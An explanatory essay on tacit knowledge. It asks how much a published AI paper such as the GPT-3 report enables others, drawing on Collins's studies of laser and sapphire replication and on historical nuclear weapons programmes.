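# Tacit Knowledge in Machine Learning Engineering and the Hazard of Published Papers

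## What does an AI paper tell its readers, and what does it leave out?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. Machine learning engineers rely on a good deal of it, and they work in a field that publishes heavily. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, describes researchers who routinely share their software openly, and a growing worry about the harm some of it could do once anyone can download it. A published result can be dangerous only to the extent that some reader can act on it, so a paper's hazard depends partly on what it leaves out.

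*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, announced in May 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user types in. The paper gives the model's design, the sizes of its eight versions, the mix of text used to train it and its scores on dozens of tests. It does not state how many chips the training took, or for how long, and OpenAI did not release the training software. Whether those gaps would have kept a reader from making a similar model depends on how people build one.

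### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as generating a sequence conditional on a prefix. The computation is mostly a long chain of multiplications, and its adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random, and their values after training are called the weights. Anyone with the file of weights can run the model without training it.

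Developers first collect text, much of it from the open web, and remove the junk and duplicates. Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token in passage after passage, and a number called the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimiser shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

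Developers count this work in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For a model like GPT-3 the sum is simple. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out the corrections costs twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. With N parameters and D tokens of training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs

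No single chip can do that in a reasonable time, or even hold the whole model while it trains. Developers therefore link hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) into a cluster and split the model across them. *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, by Hugging Face, the company that led the engineering, reports that BLOOM, an open model of 176 billion parameters, used 384 GPUs of a French state supercomputer for about three and a half months in 2022. Every three hours the team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which they could restart after a crash. Each checkpoint filled 2.3 terabytes. The weights alone take up 329 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

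After pretraining, most developers now add post-training, which consists of shorter rounds of further training. They train the model on chosen material, such as answers people wrote as examples of good behaviour, or on scores for its own attempts (reinforcement learning). Brown and colleagues did none of this with GPT-3. They typed in a description of the task, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let the model continue the text, which doesn't change its weights. In the last stage, evaluation, developers run the finished model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

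A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the loss of larger ones. It is usually a power law, L ≈ a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same percentage. Brown and colleagues found that the curve from earlier work held, with only small deviations, over a further hundredfold range of compute. Researchers use scaling laws partly for budgeting. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two of the GPT-3 team, had predicted from such curves that a giant model would keep improving, and the team used the curves to choose the model's size and the amount of training text.

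### What is in the GPT-3 paper, and what is not

The paper gives more detail than is usual in the field. One table lists the number of layers, their width, the batch size and the learning rate (how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step) for all eight models, the smallest of which has 125 million parameters. The largest has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and was trained on 3.2 million tokens per step. An appendix adds the optimiser's constants and the schedule for the learning rate, which rises over the first 375 million tokens and then falls to a tenth of its peak over 260 billion.

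"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, describes its data in similar detail. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 45 terabytes of compressed text. A classifier trained to tell curated writing from raw web text was used to filter this down to 570 gigabytes, and the paper gives the rule that turns the classifier's score into a decision to keep or drop a document. Filtered Common Crawl makes up 60 percent of the training mix, a second set of scraped web pages 22 percent, two collections of books 16 percent and Wikipedia 3 percent. The paper also reports that GPT-3 guessed the last word of a passage correctly 86.4 percent of the time on a test called LAMBADA, 18 points above the previous best, but did little better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

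On the machinery that produced all this, Brown and colleagues are brief. They write that they split the model both within each matrix multiplication and across its layers, and that they used V100 GPUs, a Nvidia chip, on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. That is nearly everything. The length of a training run follows from

T = C / (n × p × u)

where n is the number of chips, p is the theoretical speed of one chip, and u is the hardware utilisation, the share of that speed which the run achieves. A reader can find C in the paper and look up p. The paper contains neither n nor u, and u is where much of the engineering goes: a team that reaches half the utilisation pays for twice the chip-hours.

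The list of contributions at the back of the GPT-3 paper gives some idea of the work involved. Several authors wrote the training infrastructure. Prafulla Dhariwal found ways to save memory so that the whole run could use half-precision numbers, which take up less space but overflow more easily. Aditya Ramesh experimented with loss scaling, a trick for keeping very small numbers from rounding to zero. Scott Gray wrote fast low-level routines for the GPUs, and six people tuned OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models efficiently. The list doesn't explain how they did any of this, so a competitor could use it to decide whom to hire but wouldn't learn much about how to do the work.

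The paper has smaller gaps too. It lists the book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2" and doesn't say which books they contain. In six rows of the table of model sizes, the number of attention heads (parallel units within a layer) times the size of each head equals the width of the layer. In the rows for 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters it does not, and readers have to guess whether that is a design choice or a misprint. The paper does report that a bug left some of the test questions in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. It does not mention any crashes, restarts or abandoned attempts. OpenAI's public repository for the project, *gpt 3*, contains samples of the model's writing, some synthetic test data, language statistics and a short fact sheet, but neither training code nor weights.

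Even so, few leading developers now publish as much about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, and the average fell to about 40 from 58 the year before. It fell partly because the team rewrote many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute are among the subjects on which the companies disclose least, and Brown and colleagues reported on both. Their paper would still miss some indicators. To meet them, a developer must describe its data well enough for outsiders to rebuild it, which Books1 and Books2 rule out, and disclose the compute used for experiments as well as for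 the final run.

### Five things a developer can release

A laboratory can release more than a paper. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and point out that each helps different people. The table covers five layers and leaves out easy-to-use tools. Each entry in the right-hand column assumes that the reader also has everything in the rows above it.

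| Layer | What it consists of | What the reader must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The news that a method works, and roughly why | A design, software, data, chips, and the skill to combine them |
| Detailed recipe | Sizes, settings, data mix, training schedule | Working software, the data itself, chips, and people who can diagnose a failing run |
| Code | The programs that process data and train the model | The data, chips, and people who can adapt the programs to another cluster |
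| Data | The text itself, ready for training | Chips, and people to see the run through |
| Weights | The finished model | Enough hardware to run it, and some skill in using it |

OpenAI published the idea behind GPT-3 and most of the recipe. Companies can also disclose the items in these rows out of order. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release the weights of their flagship models, but they average only 30 out of 100 on Wan and colleagues' index, below the mean for all companies.

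The steps between the rows vary greatly in size. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study from the research institute Rethink Priorities, estimates that compute cost $12 million for GPT-3's final training run and $49 million for the whole project, including trial and error. Collecting the raw text would have cost about $660,000. These are an outsider's estimates with wide margins (the range for the whole project is $15 million to $130 million), but they suggest that a good recipe can save a reader the cost of some experiments, though not of the final run. Once the weights are public, the reader no longer has to pay for that run either. The same study estimates that someone could run BLOOM for a day, and generate 150 million words, with $240 of computing. The operator would need to be a very good computer science graduate who had taken a course in language processing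 and had three months to spare.

Published code helps a newcomer less than it appears to. The BLOOM team built on training software that Nvidia and Microsoft had already made public, but Hugging Face still credits engineers at both companies with extensive practical advice. Some faults appeared only when the team started all 48 machines at once. A strong laboratory may hardly need the code. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that capable actors can reconstruct it from the paper, so releasing it mostly helps the less capable, while weights matter most to people who could not afford the training. A new insight is most useful to actors who are skilled enough to apply it but had not quite reached it themselves.

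### Two kinds of harm

People who call a paper dangerous may mean either of two different things. One is misuse, in which somebody uses the technology to hurt others. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. Their analysis deals with deliberate harm of this sort and sets wider effects aside. Brown and colleagues also considered misuse, listing spam, phishing and disinformation among the possible uses of GPT-3. They had been watching forums where fraudsters and propagandists trade methods, and after the 2019 release of GPT-2, the model's predecessor, they saw much discussion of misuse, few experiments and no successful deployments.

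The other harm is acceleration. A paper can help other developers build more capable systems sooner, whatever those developers intend, and so leave less time to make the systems safe. Rethink Priorities, which is mostly concerned with this harm, studied how the spread of results affects when AI transforms society, who leads by then and by how much, and how many others are close enough to compete.

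The details Brown and colleagues left out matter differently for misuse and for acceleration. A fraudster who reads their paper cannot train GPT-3 and would not know where to begin; he needs the weights, or an account with a company that runs the model for him. The reader who matters for acceleration works at another large laboratory that already has a cluster and engineers. Such a laboratory may need to learn only that something works and is worth trying, and no author can publish a result without revealing that.

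If authors leave out the parts that are hardest to supply, a published result is very likely less dangerous in a fraudster's hands than it looks, as long as the weights stay private. It is harder to judge the danger when the reader is a rival laboratory. Researchers at Meta who set out to copy GPT-3 published their version two years after the paper, but we can't tell from the date alone whether they lacked chips, people, a reason to try, or something that Brown and colleagues knew and had not written down.

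## What is tacit knowledge, and how was it discovered in laboratories?

The idea of tacit knowledge came from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. When a team struggles to copy a published result, an outsider will find it hard to tell afterwards whether the team lacked something the original researchers never wrote down. The outsider would need to know what both teams knew, and neither could give a full list. The best evidence comes from physics, where the British sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades asking scientists which apparatus they managed to copy, from whom, and how.

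### What people know but cannot tell

Polanyi (1962) begins *Tacit Knowing* by observing that he can ride a bicycle but can't say how he keeps his balance. He could hold a completely wrong theory of it and ride just as well. He argues that this is because people attend to a whole performance while relying on its parts. A cyclist relies on many small muscular acts and could no longer ride if he gave them his full attention, just as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

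Polanyi finds the same thing in intellectual work. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist needs years of practice before he can classify new insects.

Polanyi accepts that a careful study of a cyclist would reveal some of the movements that make up the skill, but people could ride before anyone made such a study, and a learner who has mastered each movement still has to find the knack of combining them. He also thinks that teachers can pass on a skill without putting all of it into words, because the pupil has to work out whatever the instructions leave open.

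Polanyi went on to claim that all knowledge rests on tacit understanding, since a written statement conveys nothing to a person who doesn't understand it. That may well be true, but it applies equally to every paper, so it can't help anyone tell a usable paper from an unusable one. Collins asked the narrower question of what a scientist has to learn from another person to copy a particular machine.

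### The laser that nobody built from a paper

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, which produces a powerful infrared beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Earlier gas lasers had not worked above about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electric current tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by sending electric pulses across the laser rather than along it, each too short for an arc to build up. Origin had a working model in early 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970.

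The equipment for the device cost between £500 and £2,000, most of it for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Somebody who had already built the simpler of the two versions could build another in a few days. It was also obvious whether a copy worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. So neither a shortage of money nor confusion about what counted as success can explain much of the trouble that followed.

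In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, two run by the government and five in universities. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Papers citing Origin's first article were appearing at about thirteen a quarter, and preprints and internal reports were also circulating. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried.

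Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers Collins traced involved people moving for a time, as visiting fellows, students on placement or temporary workers. He heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

A circuit diagram of the laser shows a capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, connected to the upper electrode. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally stand this heavy object on the bench and run a wire up to the electrode. But a long wire has a high inductance, which keeps the current from changing quickly, and the laser wouldn't work. Anyone who had been to a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one like it. Collins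 told this story to Physics Today, and his 1974 paper has a similar one about a transformer. A scientist from Origin could see from experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant.

The more advanced version needed electrodes with a special curve called a Rogowski profile. The laboratory that supplied the design passed on the equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One team could not achieve that accuracy, and Collins estimates that better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of their lasers worked, while the team that took the written information most seriously did worst, even though that information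 was complete.

Another British group built a laser that was, as far as its members could see, an exact copy of one that worked elsewhere. The copy didn't work, they couldn't explain why, and they gave up. Asking people with working lasers might not have revealed the reason, because those people didn't fully understand their lasers either. One developer told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked.

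Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge, even though they could have put it into words. University scientists worried that larger laboratories would take their ideas and get ahead. Several answered whatever a visitor asked but volunteered nothing, which works because the visitor doesn't know what to ask. A scientist at Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove the feat but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". If readers could do it, he added, they would know as much as the author. He seems to be describing a deliberate choice at least as much as a limit of language.

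Collins does not claim that building the laser from print was impossible. He admits that a new, hands-on field suited his argument unusually well, and a capable team could reinvent the device anyway. One of the British government laboratories and a French one built the advanced version at most six months after Origin did. Some authors had also begun to publish more detail. A recent article gave scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. The American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

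Origin's scientists built the first TEA laser despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work, and a journal rejected their first article as not particularly interesting. Most British scientists learned of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, months before a journal published the details. The note was an existence proof, a report simply that something works, and it may have been more useful to them than the articles that followed.

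### Sapphire, silk and pork fat

By the end of the twentieth century, sociologists had also found tacit knowledge in other fields, including nuclear weapons development and veterinary surgery. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) returned to physics and examined a measurement that Russians had made and nobody in the West could repeat. A crystal rings when struck, and its quality factor, or Q, indicates how slowly the ringing dies away. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q to reduce noise. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got beyond about 50 million.

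The method is simple to describe. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps out the air. The experimenter then sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and records how the vibration fades. Energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is, so the skill is in preventing these losses.

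In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards, a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks testing it with 20 different suspensions, reaching a Q of about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them. They still trusted him because they had watched him work. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after another week, including 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 100 million.

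He had brought a new crystal as well as his skill, so either could have explained the result. But the group got a similar result from American-grown sapphire, and one of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the Russian crystals were probably not the explanation. The 20-year delay is weaker evidence, because Collins attributes only part of it to tacit knowledge. Western groups had been trying for only some of those years, and the Cold War had left them with few ties to Russian scientists and some doubts about the result. In July 1999 an Australian group also briefly reported an independent repetition, with the crystal hung on tungsten wire.

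Collins uses the story to sort tacit knowledge into five kinds, all of which scientists can pass on by personal contact.

Collins calls the first kind concealed knowledge, which covers tricks of the trade that people keep to themselves and details a journal has no space for. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum in exploratory runs, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. Published reports seldom mention the vacuum used in exploratory runs. When people conceal such things on purpose, a plainer name is withheld knowledge. Collins finds the category of little philosophical interest.

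Mismatched salience occurs when two people focus on different things, so one doesn't realise what needs saying and the other doesn't know what to ask. The Glasgow group hung its crystals on threads about as long as those planned for the detectors. Checkhov made his threads as short as he could, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and drain its energy. Braginsky's book on the method includes a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing for only a schematic.

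Ostensive knowledge has to be shown. The thread needs grease where it touches the crystal, and Braginsky's book recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, but there are no words for the right amount. The crystal wobbles if there is too much, and the thread sticks and slips if there is too little. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left behind. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and found that only some people had suitable skin. It recorded a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease" in its notebook.

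A scientist with unrecognised knowledge does something the right way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit. The laser builders whose transformer happened to have the right inductance had this kind of knowledge. Such knowledge often becomes explicit later, once somebody understands the physics.

Collins's last kind is uncognised or uncognisable knowledge, and his example is language. People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it, and they learn this ability by living among speakers. He saw none of this kind of knowledge pass between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, since both already shared the general language of science.

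The Glasgow physicists said that they mainly learned patience. They used to accept a Q if several runs gave the same value, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days. Collins therefore suggests that papers state how hard a result was to get. In his model entry, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and a new sample now takes about 7 runs of two hours each. The GPT-3 paper has no such entry. A reader who knows that something is both possible and hard will persist for longer. As another physicist told Collins, "Once you know it will go you can do it." He was talking about the helium-neon laser, which took great patience to line up, and he said he would never have believed in it if he hadn't known that it worked.

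Collins also describes how a difficult procedure becomes routine. Conversation and visits can reveal its hidden details, or scientific advances can explain them. The skill can also spread from person to person until most of the field has it, even though nobody can write it down, or somebody can build a machine that carries out the whole procedure when switched on. In the last two cases, the protection weakens even if the papers never improve.

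### From five kinds to three

In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins reduced the list to three kinds. Philosophia Scientiæ's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a call for papers on the book, summarises them. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't because of how they deal with one another, such as secrets and details that nobody thought to mention. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi had treated balance as the standard case of something people can't put into words, but Collins points out that engineers have built robots that ride bicycles, and he counts that as making the knowledge explicit.

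Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. To ride a bicycle in traffic, for example, a person must balance and also behave flexibly among other people, which Collins expected machines to be unable to do for the foreseeable future. The blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes him calling this kind of knowledge the one real mystery left. He writes that individuals only "borrow" it, as they borrow a language whose changes no single speaker controls.

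Most of the tacit knowledge that the laser builders and the Glasgow physicists lacked was relational. Filing an electrode or greasing a thread takes some bodily skill, but a competent experimenter could learn it quickly once he knew what to aim for.

### Is it only unstated?

Critics can object that if people could write most of this knowledge down, as with "Keep the lead short", then "tacit" just means unwritten. Collins finds relational tacit knowledge less interesting in theory, but Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on it because secrets and similar cases show how unclear the border between tacit and explicit knowledge is. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) criticizes the collective kind, arguing that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting with one another and doesn't establish that any knowledge belongs to the group as a whole.

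Collins had answered part of this in the sapphire paper. Those he calls reductionists expect science to explain every human ability one day, so that even uncognisable knowledge would become merely unrecognised. He replies that this makes little difference to the study of experiments, because whatever scientists put into words still rests on abilities, such as language, that nobody can yet explain. As long as science keeps developing, there will also be new experiments, and each goes through a stage when nobody fully understands it and people pass on part of the skill without words.

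The second half of that reply is more convincing. A physicist can write "keep the lead short" only if he knows that the lead's length matters, and at first the laser builders did not know this. The critics are probably right that most such know-how can be written down eventually, but a result may be most sensitive while it is new. For the laser, that period was short. By the time Collins published in 1974, two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. Buyers needed very little of the know-how, much like people who download a model's weights.

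Psychologists have since tested the critics' view in practice. After well-known results failed to replicate in the early 2010s, reformers began to publish their materials, data and procedures in full. For *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues followed 16 Dutch projects, mostly in psychology, whose funder required them to repeat earlier studies as exactly as possible. They interviewed the project leaders and about 20 of their colleagues, and watched six of the experiments.

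Many of the researchers had expected to follow the original procedure like a recipe, but couldn't. One said that the paper she was repeating was good, but that her team could not have reproduced its analysis without talking to the authors. Another read something different in the instructions each time she reread them. The detailed protocols that the projects then produced also had gaps. A laboratory manager who worked on several joint studies had to ask the people who wrote the protocols to clarify them, once in a video meeting. Other skills took practice. An assistant whose job was to put participants under stress learned to be "strict and cold" by copying her supervisor, who also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants.

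The Dutch teams tried to settle what would count as a fair copy before the results came in, whereas Collins's physicists had argued about it afterward. One team debated whether a success rate of 50 or 75 percent should count as replicating an original rate of 98 percent, and chose 75.

On the whole, the Dutch study supports both sides. Much of what the papers lacked could be put into words, since their authors could supply it when asked, and a message or a call took far less time than Checkhov's two weeks in Glasgow. But people discovered most of the gaps, including those in very carefully written protocols, only when they tried to do the work. The remedy also depended on authors being willing to answer, which a fraudster or a rival laboratory can't count on.

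## Has missing know-how slowed the spread of dangerous technology before?

Governments that set out to build nuclear weapons could seldom count on help from those that already had them, so their programmes show how far a determined team can get by working from documents. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) conclude that designers rely on skills they have never written down, and that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". MacKenzie (1996) reprints the article with light edits in *Knowing Machines*.

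Physics textbooks and diagrams would survive a long break in weapons work, but skills decay without practice and are lost when the people who have them die. After perhaps two generations, a government that wanted a bomb would have to develop much of the skill again, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why that should be easier the second time. They leave open whether such a break is likely or desirable. More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

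### How Los Alamos underestimated the work

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The lectures show that the idea of an atomic bomb was essentially complete by then. Some physicists thought little else remained to be done. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because putting a bomb together would be easy once others had produced the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes).

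J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, guessed in 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Part of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much came from practical work that the physicists had expected to be simple. They had thought they could buy one major component from the military, but they designed and tested it mostly by themselves. In 1944 they had to abandon one of their designs because of an unexpected property of plutonium, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning.

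The abandoned design is poor evidence for tacit knowledge, because the team lacked a measurement that anybody could have written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the rest of the story has a similar weakness, since the physicists may have needed only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the history suggests that the physicists needed tacit knowledge too, but historians had not written it with this question in mind.

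### Copying a bomb with the plans in hand

In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb, and the Soviet team decided that copying it would be safest. It still took them four years, slightly longer than the whole American project. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, he had to explain why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

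Britain had plans for the bomb and more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission. After Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them helped to write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. In 1944 British planners had expected an atomic research establishment, covering both reactors and weapons, to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, including over 1,000 working only on weapons. The bomb took five years, and its designers changed the design twice. They had known from the start what the finished bomb should look like, but often didn't know how to make its parts.

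American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a successfully tested bomb, but the Pakistanis reportedly needed several more years to master it. One official said a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks the gift hardly speeded up the programme.

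These durations are rough evidence at best. Nearly every programme had to produce its own fissile material, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been ready at the start. The Soviet team was also building a nuclear industry in a country devastated by the war. British organisations with other priorities held back skilled staff.

The second US nuclear weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore, California, in 1952, looks like the clearest case. It could use everything Los Alamos had written down and draw on the national stock of fissile material, yet its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the bomb standing. Dennis takes this to show how little documents help people who have never built a bomb. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so its failures are weaker evidence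 about copying than he suggests. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme succeeded on its first test, which they admit counts against a strong version of their argument.

Countries that built the bomb later gained a great deal from knowing that it was possible. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project and testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off". The Soviet Union moved from modest research to an all-out programme that same year. Britain's test in 1952 helped to persuade the French that a middle-sized country could build a bomb. Later teams also knew which approaches had worked, so they could fund one instead of several. This knowledge affected whether governments started a programme and how they spent their money, but it did much less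 to shorten the work once they had started.

### What the designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, discussing only unclassified matters. By the late 1980s designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said these hadn't replaced personal skill. The programs were approximations, so someone had to judge which parts of the output to trust. A prediction within 25 percent of the measured explosive yield counted as "pretty good".

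New designers learned this judgement by working beside older ones. One interviewee said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful, and another said full training took ten. The United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One of them tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but said he couldn't because it was "too dynamic."

In 1958 the United States began a three-year pause in nuclear testing. Older laboratory staff recalled that people trusted the programs more as the pause went on, especially after some senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal.

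Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive for claiming that nothing can replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have liked to claim that their programs were enough.

A more serious difficulty is that almost all of the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, in which a small change could cause a failure. Simpler weapons tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore good evidence about what it takes to keep building the most advanced weapons, but weaker evidence about what a newcomer needs to build one that works at all.

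### Three physicists and a library

In 1964, Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists with recent doctorates who were new to weapons work, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to build a bomb.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that has obtained many of the records, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help but had to avoid secret information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. They chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They finished their final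 report in December 1966, after three person-years of work, and considered the design credible without a test.

It is unclear whether the design would have worked. According to Dobson, a Livermore weapons designer named James Frank told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that Dobson was recalling the remark decades later. Censors have removed most of the official evaluation, and what remains is critical. Livermore's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence the experiment succeeded, and that people who cite it to show that designing a bomb is easy may be misleading their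 readers.

Records released since then weaken his case a little. Frank, who travelled with the physicists to brief government agencies, told audiences that the experiment had succeeded, one of only two unclassified facts about it. A 1967 State Department notice also called the design workable. Neither document includes the calculations behind the claim, so the yield remains in doubt.

Someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank thought not. Livermore selected its staff strictly, he said, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. By 1964 they could also read two decades of open research in neighbouring fields, which the scientists at Los Alamos had lacked.

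If Frank was right about the result, the experiment is a real problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because three able people with a library and a computer had designed a bomb without an apprenticeship. But they designed it only on paper. An appendix to their report includes an estimate that the plants for producing plutonium would cost $60 million and need several hundred people to run them. The physicists never had to cast, machine or assemble anything, and the Soviet and British teams had spent much of their time on those tasks.

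### States can pay for the delay

Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme. It makes early failures more likely and the work slower and more expensive. That fits the cases well, because a state can usually bear all three.

States can also train people. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Carrigan (2007) reports in *Learning to build the bomb* that this mass exodus never happened. Countries with successful weapons programs almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often for training in civilian nuclear power, and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Iranian engineers had good written information on centrifuges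 (machines for enriching uranium), but they lost many of the machines before tracing the fault to the way technicians handled the parts. Having to find the cause themselves probably delayed them by weeks.

Iraq shows that buying equipment doesn't remove the need for such learning. Its nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a large technical workforce and a thorough search of the open literature, and it bought much of its machinery from Western companies. By 1991 it still had no weapon. Inspectors found at least five designs. According to an American weapons designer, each improved on the last, but all were primitive. One assessment called the shortage of skilled people Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel". An Israeli air raid in 1981 and the interception of some purchases also held the programme back, so nobody can say how many years of the delay were due to the lack of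 skill.

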